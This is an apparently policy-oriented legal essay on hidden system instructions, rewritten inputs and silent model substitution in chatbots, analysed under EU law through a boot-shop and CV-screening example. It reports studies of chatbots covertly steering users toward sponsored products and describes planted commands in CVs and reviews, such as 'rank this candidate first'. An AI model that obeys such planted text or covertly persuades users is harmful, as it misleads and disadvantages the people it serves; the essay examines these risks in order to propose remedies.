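In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately limited the quality of some of Claude Fable 5's answers about developing advanced AI, and did not tell users. Fortune (2026) quotes the system card, the technical document published with the model, as describing this as "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Those users could easily have concluded that their problem was harder than it was.

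Willison (2026) reported on 11 June, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, that Anthropic had apologised after strong criticism and promised to make these safeguards visible. Anthropic's apps now show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Visible safeguards help people with bad intentions learn which requests trigger them. But Anthropic accepts that its checks also catch harmless requests, and people can report such a mistake only if they know about it.

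### How much unseen instructions change answers

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where a model receives information about the user. They used six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, covering characteristics such as religion, political opinion and disability. In one condition, the description was in the system instructions, for example that the model was talking to a Christian. In another, it was in the user's message, for example "I am a Christian". Each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each text was.

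For each group described, the researchers calculated the range by subtracting the lowest score from the highest. For example, if a model's descriptions of centrists score 0.1 for the friendliest audience and 0.7 for the most hostile one, the range for centrists is 0.6. The table shows how much larger the average range was when the information was in the system instructions.

| Maker | Smaller model | Larger model |
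|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

When the system instructions identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of maintaining economic inequality. It described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right, when the user's message contained that information instead.

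The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. For most models, information in the system instructions moved the rankings further from those the model gave without any information about the user.

However, the system instructions also told the model to stay true to the user's identity in its answer, while the user's message contained no such request. Some of the difference may therefore come from that extra sentence rather than from position. The experiment is good evidence that one or two unseen sentences can change an answer considerably, but weaker evidence that position alone can. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

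*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment that more closely resembles the boot shop example. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so about 20% of participants would have chosen one by chance.

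| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

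Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Concealment halved the effect of the persuasion, from about 41 points above chance to about 21, but made it much harder to notice. Only 14.6% of participants in the concealment group reported any bias.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Knowing about the promotion did not protect most people from it. After participants in the persuasion groups learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five points.

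C's line about its own brand falls between the second and third rows, and the results in the second row did not differ significantly from those for the search engine. If C instead wrote "convince customers to buy our own brand", the larger effects would be more relevant. Participants paid nothing for the book, so D might compare €200 boots more carefully than they compared books. On the other hand, C need not specify any sales techniques. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users toward harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

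### What companies publish

Most providers keep their system instructions secret and tell their models not to reveal them, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh. Others voluntarily publish some of theirs. In May 2025, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that, of the major AI companies checked, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few that had made theirs public.

When providers publish versions of their instructions, outsiders can track the changes. Within months, Anthropic's instructions for Claude went from permitting some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic examples. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then added a similar permission on 12 July. On 15 July, it told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs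 of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If firm A published the instructions for its own chatbot, D would still not see what B and C had written for the shopping assistant. The published text would also omit anything the software adds to particular conversations, such as remembered facts about the user. Readers also can't easily verify that the published text is the one in use. The person who edited Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed xAI's internal review, and someone who can do that could also leave a public copy unchanged.

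Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since detailed instructions may help people get round safeguards or copy a product. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann, Pi and Singh, 73% considered the security risks of publication a valid concern, but 89% wanted some transparency. Only 27% wanted the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. Most wanted the information when they first used a system and again when it was updated. The sample was small and most participants used AI at least several times a week, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

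### Detecting a change from outside

Users can rarely tell from a single answer that something has changed. Asking the chatbot is unreliable because the same instructions shape its reply and may require it to hide them. Comparing answers over time is also difficult. Anthropic initially had trouble distinguishing the complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback, even though it knew what it had changed.

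Auditors can do better with repeated tests. Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each providing access to one model through one company) and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These show how likely the model is to produce each possible token. Because the values always fluctuate a little, the researchers looked for large and lasting shifts.

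Researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. The test costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or edited instructions. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, provided. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier findings, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

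Other audits test whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the possible substitutes as a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether. The provider may substitute one intentionally or by mistake.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at lower prices or in countries the makers do not serve. They identified 17 resellers, which 187 research papers had used, and tested three in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers.

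A fingerprint is evidence of substitution but not proof, and technical faults could also cause a low score. The three resellers do not represent the whole market, and they represent official providers even less. But if firm B bought access from such a reseller, it might not know which model was answering its customers.

Substitution is harder to detect if the provider does it only some of the time. If a cheaper model answers one request in ten, a customer who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of receiving at least one answer from that model (1 − 0.9¹⁰), with no way to tell which. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for partial substitution that needs only the text of many responses. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that made no substitutions. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of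 16 settings.

These rates are good enough to select services for closer investigation, but not to accuse a company after one test. Suppose an auditor tests 100 services, five of which substitute a model in this way. At a 69% detection rate, the test would catch three or four of the five. At the highest false-alarm rate, it would also flag six or seven of the other 95, so most alarms would be false.

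D could not run such an audit on the boot shop's assistant anyway. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users typically see only a fixed interface and have no control over the internal logs or how the system generates its answers. B has the logs and could check whether the model that answered is the one B ordered, if its supplier reports the model's name correctly.

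## Whether the Act protects users when instructions or inputs are altered

D cannot tell from an answer whether someone has altered the assistant's instructions, so D's protection depends on whether the law makes anyone disclose the change. The argument that EU law has a gap here has four steps:

1. An AI system's output depends on instructions and inputs that the user cannot see.
2. The AI Act does not require anyone to tell an ordinary user what these are, or that they have changed.
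3. Other EU law does not reliably require it either.
4. Companies and outsiders can therefore mislead users who have no way to notice or object.

An "ordinary user" here is someone like D, who is using a system that is not high-risk.

### Whether hidden instructions matter

The experiments on hidden instructions leave little doubt that step 1 is true, but a critic could accept it and deny that it matters. Shoppers have never seen the instructions a shop gives its staff. A salesperson on commission may steer D towards expensive boots, and no law requires the shop to publish the manager's memo. Customers allow for this because they know how shops work.

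This comparison is fair for a modest preference on a shop's own website, but not for other alterations. A salesperson hears the question D asked, while firm B's software may pass a different one to the model. D would also notice if a less experienced colleague took over halfway through a conversation, but may not notice a switch to a weaker model. And people do not yet seem to allow for the motives behind a chatbot's answers as they do for a salesperson's. In the e-book experiment, most participants who used a persuasive chatbot could not identify the promoted books.

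Step 1 establishes dependence but not harm. Correcting D's spelling, for example, changes what the model receives, but D would hardly want to be told about it. The legal question is worth asking only for alterations that would matter to the user.

### What the AI Act requires

#### The notice that a system is AI

Article 50(1) entitles D to know that the assistant is an AI. The provision is meant to help people decide how far to trust a system. That purpose could support a broader duty of disclosure, because D can hardly judge a recommendation without knowing that shop C has told the assistant to favour high-margin goods. The European Commission also wants providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI in a way that avoids deception or manipulation throughout the interaction.

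But the article specifies that people must know they "are interacting with an AI system". A purpose can help a court interpret an unclear word, but it is a weak basis for adding a second message. The Commission's account of the notice covers only the system's artificial, non-human nature. For long voice conversations, the Commission suggests periodic reminders, particularly if the system's role changes. If the assistant moved from answering questions about sizes to selling travel insurance, a reminder would be appropriate, but it would only repeat that D is talking to an AI.

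The guidance that agents must disclose on whose behalf they act comes closer to protecting users from altered instructions. If D's booking agent has a hidden instruction to prefer inns that pay its provider a commission, the agent is acting partly for the provider, and D has as much reason as the innkeeper to know this.

Under the Commission's guidance, however, the agent must identify itself to D at key steps, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. D would learn that an AI is reporting back, but not which other systems contributed or what instructions they had. A court may be reluctant to extend the duty to name the person behind an agent any further, because it already goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1). The guidance would also add little on C's own website, where D already knows whose assistant it is.

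#### The exception for unaltered input

Article 50(2) is the only transparency rule that mentions altered input. A provider need not mark an output if the system leaves the deployer's input, or its meaning, largely unchanged. This might seem to require B to disclose a substantial rewrite of D's question.

The Act does not protect users whose instructions or inputs are altered, because losing the exception only means that the output needs a mark. B must mark the assistant's advice whether or not the software rewrote D's question, because the advice is new synthetic text. The mark shows that AI produced the answer but not what D originally asked.

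The rewritten question can stay unmarked because the Commission exempts an agent's intermediate processing steps and text that passes only between machines. Providers also do not have to keep a full record of where a text came from and how it was changed. A journalist who ran the assistant's answer through a detector would learn nothing about the words that B's software had dropped.

#### Input data, accuracy and security in high-risk systems

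Article 26(4) requires deployers to use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, but it covers only high-risk systems and concerns the quality of the data, not disclosure. It also fits system instructions badly, even if they count as input data. A set of CVs can be representative, but it is hard to see how an instruction to mark down career breaks could be. The relevance requirement is more useful, because an instruction or document unrelated to the system's purpose would fail it.

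Article 15 covers more kinds of alteration. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a new model that makes a CV-screening tool less accurate could put the vendor in breach. They must be as resilient as possible to internal faults, such as a bug that deletes part of a CV. They must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. An applicant who hides the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV fits this description, because applicants are allowed to submit a CV but not to change the ranking.

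That wording covers insiders less clearly. An employee who edits instructions without permission, as someone at xAI did with Grok, is not obviously a third party. A vendor or employer who deliberately changes its own instructions is neither unauthorised nor a third party. Article 15(5), which protects companies from outsiders, therefore does not protect applicants from the companies themselves.

The Omnibus may also have made the security requirement easier to meet. Under the new Article 42(3) in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a high-risk system is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Recital 19 of the Omnibus limits this to requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity under that law. If the declaration covers passwords and software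 updates but not commands hidden in documents, the vendor should still have to show that its tool resists such commands.

Deemed compliance does not cover accuracy or consistent performance, and it might not last if the model is changed. Schnurr reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an update is more likely to count as a substantial modification if it enables new attack scenarios. A new model that follows hidden commands more readily would enable them.

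None of these provisions requires the vendor or employer to tell an applicant that the instructions or inputs have been altered, and none applies to the shopping assistant.

#### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) does apply to the shopping assistant, because it bans manipulative techniques in any AI system. All its conditions must be met, however, and C's line about high-margin goods would probably fail the last one:

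| Condition | C's line about high-margin goods |
|---|---|
| A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Arguable if the assistant hides the preference; unlikely if it only lists those goods first |
| The person's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired | Plausible if the assistant gives false reasons |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Plausible, but hard to prove for one customer |
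| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely for a pair of boots |

To decide whether the last condition is met, a court would probably look for serious harm to at least some individuals. An authority could try to add up the losses instead, because the article also covers harm to a group. If the line made 50,000 customers overpay by €20 each, together they would lose €1 million. But that reading would make almost any successful misleading advertisement that used AI a prohibited practice, like social scoring.

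Hidden instructions could cause such harm in financial advice. For example, a chatbot could steer a saver with €50,000 into a fund that charges 1.5 percentage points more a year than a similar one. If the cheaper fund grows by 5% a year after fees and the other by 3.5%, the saver would have about €33,000 less after 20 years.

Where the ban applies, it protects people better than a notice would because the company may not use the technique at all, but someone still has to discover the hidden instruction.

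#### Whether "safe prompt design" must be disclosed

Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists "safe prompt design" among the safeguards against AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of generating it. A provider that relies on its system instructions as a safeguard would therefore need evidence that they work, and might have to show the instructions to an authority.

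Neither the recital nor the new ban requires the provider to show users its instructions. Publishing them could weaken the safeguard, because people trying to get round it would know its exact wording, and providers must account for foreseeable circumvention. The recital does establish that the wording of instructions can help determine whether a system is lawful, but only for these two kinds of material.

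Step 2 therefore holds for ordinary users, but it would be an overstatement for job applicants, who will have a right to be notified and to receive an explanation under the high-risk rules.

### What other EU law adds

The AI Act leaves EU consumer and data protection law in place (Article 2(7) and (9)), so D may have rights elsewhere.

#### Misleading sales practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers through what they say or leave out. It addresses step 3 best because an authority can judge the assistant's answer without seeing its instructions. Suppose the assistant tells D that a €220 pair is the most waterproof in the shop, although a €140 pair is better. If that is likely to affect D's decision, C has misled D, even unintentionally, whether the cause was C's line or the model's mistake.

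The Directive helps less if everything the assistant says is true but it recommends high-margin boots first. Traders must disclose the commercial intent of a practice unless it is already apparent from the context, but Shop C can reply that everyone knows a shop wants to sell. That reply is convincing if the assistant is called "Shop C's assistant", but much less so if it is called an "independent boot adviser".

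More specific rules on ranking do not cover this case. A trader that lets consumers search among goods from different sellers must disclose the main factors that determine the ranking, but C sells all its goods itself. Traders must also disclose payments for a higher place in search results. If a boot maker paid C to appear first, C would have to disclose this, provided that a court treats a chatbot's answer as search results. C's high margin is not such a payment, although the effect on D may be the same.

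#### Information before and during a contract

The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to describe the main characteristics of goods and services before a sale. For boots, these include the material and the price, but not the reason for the recommendation. Traders must also disclose if they have personalised a price by automated means. If C's instructions made the assistant quote D a higher price because D seemed wealthy, C would have to tell D that the price was personalised. No equivalent rule covers a recommendation personalised for the same reason.

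People who subscribe to a chatbot have more protection. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that AI functions may be an essential characteristic of such a service, and a named model might be one too. Under Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and services, a trader that changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract must have a valid reason stated in the contract and clearly inform the consumer. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the trader must normally give advance notice and let the consumer end the contract.

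A company that permanently replaced a subscriber's model with a weaker one might therefore have to tell the subscriber about the change, which is an exception to step 3. But the company could describe its service loosely, such as "access to our latest models", and argue that a replacement is not a change. A temporary switch for a single message may be too minor to count. This directive would probably not help D, who has no subscription to the shop's assistant.

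#### Personal data

Under the GDPR, D can ask for a copy of their personal data. If B's logs link the conversation to D's account or device, the copy should include the rewritten question and any saved notes, such as "weak ankle, will pay up to €250". D could then compare the rewritten question with the original and discover an alteration that was not visible on the screen.

D would first have to suspect something, and B might already have deleted the logs. C's line about margins would not be in the copy, because it is the same for every customer and so is not D's personal data. The right to information about an automated decision's logic does not help either, since a boot recommendation has no legal or similarly significant effect.

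The GDPR also requires fair processing. An authority might well consider it unfair to rewrite people's questions secretly and against their interests, but the principle is too general for D to know in advance what B must disclose.

An attack that exposes personal data can create a clear duty to inform users. If text planted in a review makes the assistant send D's conversation to a stranger, that is a personal data breach. The company responsible for the data must tell D without undue delay if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to D's rights and freedoms. This duty does not apply if the planted text only changes which boots the assistant recommends.

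#### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Selling its own stock does not make C's web shop an online platform, and neither do customer reviews if they are only a minor, ancillary feature.

A marketplace with thousands of sellers is usually a platform. If its assistant ranked their offers mainly by the commission the marketplace earns, the marketplace would probably have to disclose that. It could do so in its terms and conditions, although the European Commission considers a notice about AI insufficient there because people are unlikely to see it. Very small platforms are generally exempt from the ranking disclosure.

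Step 3 is therefore right about notice. EU law requires notice for some subscriptions, marketplaces, personalised prices and data breaches, but not for many ordinary conversations with a shop's chatbot. Its rules on misleading content are much stronger, and C may not give D such content regardless of the instructions behind it.

### Four alterations in the boot shop

Suppose D asks for waterproof boots "but not leather". C has told the assistant to favour high-margin goods. B's software shortens the request and drops the words about leather. A has replaced the model with one that overlooks details more often. An outsider has hidden a command in a customer review telling the assistant to praise a particular leather boot. The assistant recommends that boot, which also has a high margin.

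| Alteration | AI Act | Other EU law | Must anyone tell D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C favours high-margin goods | Ban on manipulation, if the harm is significant | Ban on misleading practices | Only if silence would mislead D |
| B rewrites D's question | No duty about the question; B must mark the answer | Ban on misleading practices; GDPR access to stored text | Only if D asks for the data |
| A replaces the model | A must update its documentation for B | Mainly the contract between A and B | No |
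| An outsider plants text | No specific duty for B or C | Ban on fake reviews, if a trader is behind it; GDPR if data leaks | Only after a serious data breach |

If the assistant adds that the boots "meet all your requirements", the statement is false and C is responsible for it as the seller. C may not know why the assistant said this, because B's software dropped the words and C cannot see the shortened question. D will probably assume that the AI misunderstood.

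A could also put B in breach by replacing the model, even if B changes nothing. If B relies on a watermark built into the old model and the new one lacks it, B no longer marks its text as Article 50(2) requires. A's updated documentation should warn B, but a customer who received unmarked text in the meantime would not hear that the watermark was missing.

The replacement may affect only some customers. Schnurr describes how providers route randomly selected users to a new version to compare it with the current one. Users may opt in to such tests, though he does not suggest that they always do. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds no regulated way to run real-world tests of general-purpose models or systems that are not high-risk, so it is unclear what A would have to tell the users involved.

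Even if D learned of all four alterations, it would be hard to establish which one caused the recommendation. Each could be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. An investigator would need to run D's question several times under each combination, because answers vary. D cannot do this, and neither can C without help from A and B.

### The same alterations in recruitment

The four alterations have close equivalents in the CV-screening system, and the law that applies to that system will change considerably on 2 December 2027. The third column assumes that the tool is not an older one exempt under Article 111(2).

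| Alteration | Before 2 December 2027 | From that date, in addition | What a rejected applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer tells the tool to mark down career breaks | Equality law; GDPR | Duties to follow the manual and monitor the tool; the employer may become the provider | That the employer used AI; the effect of the break, if they ask and it was a main element |
| The vendor's software shortens a CV and omits a job | GDPR rules on accurate data | Accuracy and robustness under Article 15 | The stored version, if they ask for their data |
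| The vendor replaces the model | No high-risk duty | Consistent performance; a new assessment if the change is a substantial modification | Nothing about the replacement |
| Another applicant hides a command in a CV | No high-risk duty | Resistance to attack under Article 15(5), or deemed compliance | Nothing |

The employer's instruction to mark down career breaks may already be indirect sex discrimination unless the employer can justify it, because women take more breaks to care for children. The AI Act improves the applicant's chance of discovering it. If an explanation states that a three-year break lowered the applicant's score by 15 points, the applicant learns the instruction's effect even if the employer never discloses its wording.

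An explanation is less useful if the alteration affected someone else's application. Suppose the employer interviews the top 20 candidates, and three of them used hidden commands to get there, displacing three honest applicants. If one of those three asks why they weren't selected, the employer might reply that the applicant scored 70 and the cut-off was 71. Both figures are correct, but the cut-off would have been lower without the hidden commands, and the employer may not know this either.

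Article 26(4) could help here. An employer that controls how CVs enter the tool could remove text that a human reader cannot see before the tool scores the CVs. A hidden command is not relevant to choosing a shop assistant, so there is a good argument that the duty to use relevant data requires this simple check.

Applicants may be better informed during a test of a screening tool than in its normal use. If a vendor tests an unreleased tool on real applicants under Article 60, it must generally obtain their informed consent, which means telling them about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision to take part. Once the tool is on sale, the vendor can replace its model without telling applicants or asking for their consent.

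### Whether users can object without knowing

Step 4 omits a useful right. Consumers who buy goods online can normally return them within 14 days without giving a reason. D does not need to know why the assistant recommended the leather boots in order to return them.

This weakens the argument as it applies to ordinary online shopping, but the right has limits. D may not discover that the boots leak until after the 14 days, and may have to pay for wear if they return boots they have walked in. Someone satisfied with a €220 pair may never find out that the shop had a better pair for €140. People who follow a chatbot's advice about a debt or an illness may have nothing to return, and a rejected applicant has not bought anything.

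A person can also complain about a false statement without knowing what produced it. Knowing about the alteration matters most when users blame their own question, or when each statement is true but the selection is biased, since a user who notices nothing wrong has no reason to complain.

The argument is therefore right that EU law seldom requires anyone to disclose how an assistant's misleading results came about. It does not establish that altering an assistant's instructions is generally lawful, because EU law prohibits many of those results.

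### Possible remedies

Four remedies could narrow the gap, at different costs:

| Remedy | Trade secrecy | Risk of misuse | Notice fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full instructions | Exposes work that competitors could copy | High where the text contains safeguards | Low, because few people would read them |
| Notify users of material alterations | Low if the notice describes the effect | Low, except for changes to safeguards | High if minor changes count |
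| Keep a public change log | Low if entries are summaries | Moderate, because it shows when safeguards changed | Low |
| Give auditors access | Low if they keep the text confidential | Low | None |

**Publication** of C's instructions might tell D little, though it sounds like the most complete remedy. An instruction might read "prefer tier A items", which D could not understand without the shop's internal price list. Publication would also leave out commands hidden in reviews and changes to D's question. It is most useful to researchers and journalists, who can compare versions over time.

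**A notice of material alteration** could be a single sentence, such as "This assistant favours products on which the shop earns more." This would tell D what matters without revealing the exact wording. The difficulty is defining "material" so that users don't get a notice for every corrected spelling mistake.

Testing the effect of C's line would work better than counting changed words. Suppose B runs 500 typical questions with and without the line, and the first recommendation differs in 190 cases (38%). When B runs the questions twice without the line, the first recommendation differs in 15 cases (3%) because the model's answers vary. The line therefore accounts for about 35 percentage points. If most of those changes favour more expensive boots, C should have to disclose the preference. A reminder to mention emergency services may change just as many answers, but it serves the user's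 interests and needs no notice.

The notice would be only a partial remedy, since the warning and labels in the e-book experiment did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. But it would give D a reason to ask for other options and give an authority a clear statement to check.

**A change log** would record when and why instructions or models changed. B could generate it automatically whenever a shop saves new instructions, so even a small shop could afford one. Few customers would read it, but someone who received strange advice on 3 March could see that the shop had changed its sales instructions on 2 March. Entries about safeguards could give only the date, or appear after a delay, so that the log does not help people get round them.

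The main weakness of a log is that companies write it themselves. It also does not record planted text, and it may omit the most important change if an employee bypasses the normal editing process.

**Access for auditors** handles trade secrets best. Auditors could see instructions in confidence, much as an authority or court sees disputed secrets under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They could also run the 16 combinations in the boot-shop case, if A, B and C all had to cooperate. But they would examine only a sample of systems, and D would learn nothing during the conversation.

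The best combination would be a short notice to users when an instruction favours the company over them, and access for auditors to the full text and history of the instructions. The notice would give users the fact they are most likely to need, and auditors could check whether it is true. Publishing every instruction would add some scrutiny, but it would also lead to much more misuse and loss of secrets.

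The Commission could recommend all this in guidance, but Article 50(1) is too narrow to require notice of altered instructions, so making it compulsory would take new legislation. In the meantime, B could require shops to disclose sales preferences as a condition of using its assistant.

### What US federal buyers ask for

Large customers can also obtain information through their contracts. In the United States, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to include certain terms when they buy large language models. According to the Department of Energy (2026), these terms are based on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

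The memo implements Executive Order 14319, which lets vendors be open about ideological judgments built into a model by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Vendors can choose among these, so the order creates no general duty to disclose the prompt.

According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model, system or data cards, resources for users and a way for users to give feedback. They may also ask about training, evaluations, enterprise-level controls and modifications by third parties. Information about third-party modifications is the most relevant to altered instructions, because it could show what a firm in B's position had changed in A's model. But agencies do not have to request it, and the list does not expressly include system prompts.

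Buyers also have less power over developers further up the supply chain. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes a warning in the memo that an agency buying through a third party depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. Under the memo, agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, criticises the memo for giving vendors flexibility over what they disclose, letting them evaluate themselves and being lenient on existing contracts.

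The General Services Administration, which handles much US federal purchasing, issued its own AI contract policy on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

These rules are closer to the EU's duty to give employers a manual than to a right for users. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that vendors must give the information to the agency. A member of the public who uses the agency's chatbot does not automatically receive it. The principles also mainly concern truth and ideology, so an instruction to favour high-margin boots would matter only if it made the answers untrue. A shop could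 ask B similar questions before signing a contract, but it has far less bargaining power than the US government, and in this case the shop wrote the instruction itself.

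## Who enforces the duties and what a user can do

Unlike a US federal agency, D has no contract through which to demand information about the shopping assistant. D can complain to a public authority with strong investigative powers, but must first find the right one.

### Which authority supervises which company

National market surveillance authorities supervise most providers and deployers. Article 75(1), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

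- systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube, Amazon Store, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google Search among the designated services.

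National authorities remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise fall into the first group, mainly because specialist supervisors already exist. These are AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The exceptions do not cover systems inside very large platforms.

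The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. One chatbot can therefore have two supervisors:

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A's own chatbot, which D uses at home | AI Office | Nobody, because D is not a deployer |
| A's own chatbot on shop C's website | AI Office | National authority |
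| B's assistant, built on A's model, on C's website | National authority | National authority |
| B's assistant inside a very large marketplace | AI Office | National authority, unless B and the marketplace belong to the same group |
| The CV-screening tool built on A's model | National authority | National authority |

In the fourth row, oddly, B answers to the AI Office because the marketplace is so large, while the marketplace itself, as a deployer, answers to a national authority. B also has two supervisors for one product, since a national authority still supervises the copy on C's website.

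EU institutions have their own supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor. It can fine them up to €750,000 for breaking the transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can formally ask the Office to act. The authority must give the facts and its reasons, and the Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

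### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can seek information from a company by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. It must comply with a formal decision, though it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice.

The Office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court to authorise the inspection, the court checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and retain relevant data. It can use its powers after a user complains, even before opening a formal investigation.

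During an investigation, the company may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding under Article 75b. For example, A might promise to redesign its chatbot so that shops cannot switch off the notice that it is an AI. A might also offer to log every change to the chatbot's instructions, which the Act does not require for ordinary chatbots.

If the case continues, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the Act. It can then order corrections and impose a fine. It must publish the decision and name the company but protect confidential information, so the published version would probably not quote the instructions.

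#### Whether these powers cover system instructions

Articles 75a to 75c do not mention system instructions, but the powers are broad enough to cover them. Instructions are data that a company holds, and the Office could hardly assess a chatbot's behaviour without them.

The Office would still need to connect its request to a duty in the Act. It could easily justify asking whether A's instructions tell the chatbot to deny being an AI or to use manipulative techniques that the Act prohibits. It would have more trouble justifying a request made only to learn whether the chatbot favours expensive boots, because the Act does not require A to disclose that.

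Past versions are harder to obtain. Suppose A changes its instructions on 2 March, D complains on 10 March, and the Office orders A to retain its data in June. The order protects only what still exists in June. If A has overwritten the old text, inspectors can question the engineers and search for backups, but they may never see the exact wording. Many software companies keep a history of every change, but a shop that edits its assistant on a settings page may not.

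National authorities have similar basic powers over B and C under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. They can require documents, data and technical information. If they also need information about A's model, Article 75(3) lets them obtain it through the AI Office, but only when they are investigating a high-risk system. They could therefore use Article 75(3) for the CV-screening tool but not for the boot shop.

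The AI Office may use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. If A's instructions showed a misleading sales practice but no breach of the Act, a consumer authority would have to obtain the instructions itself.

### Fines and daily penalties

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, "whichever is higher", as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 staff.

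| Firm | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Larger firm | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Large firm | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

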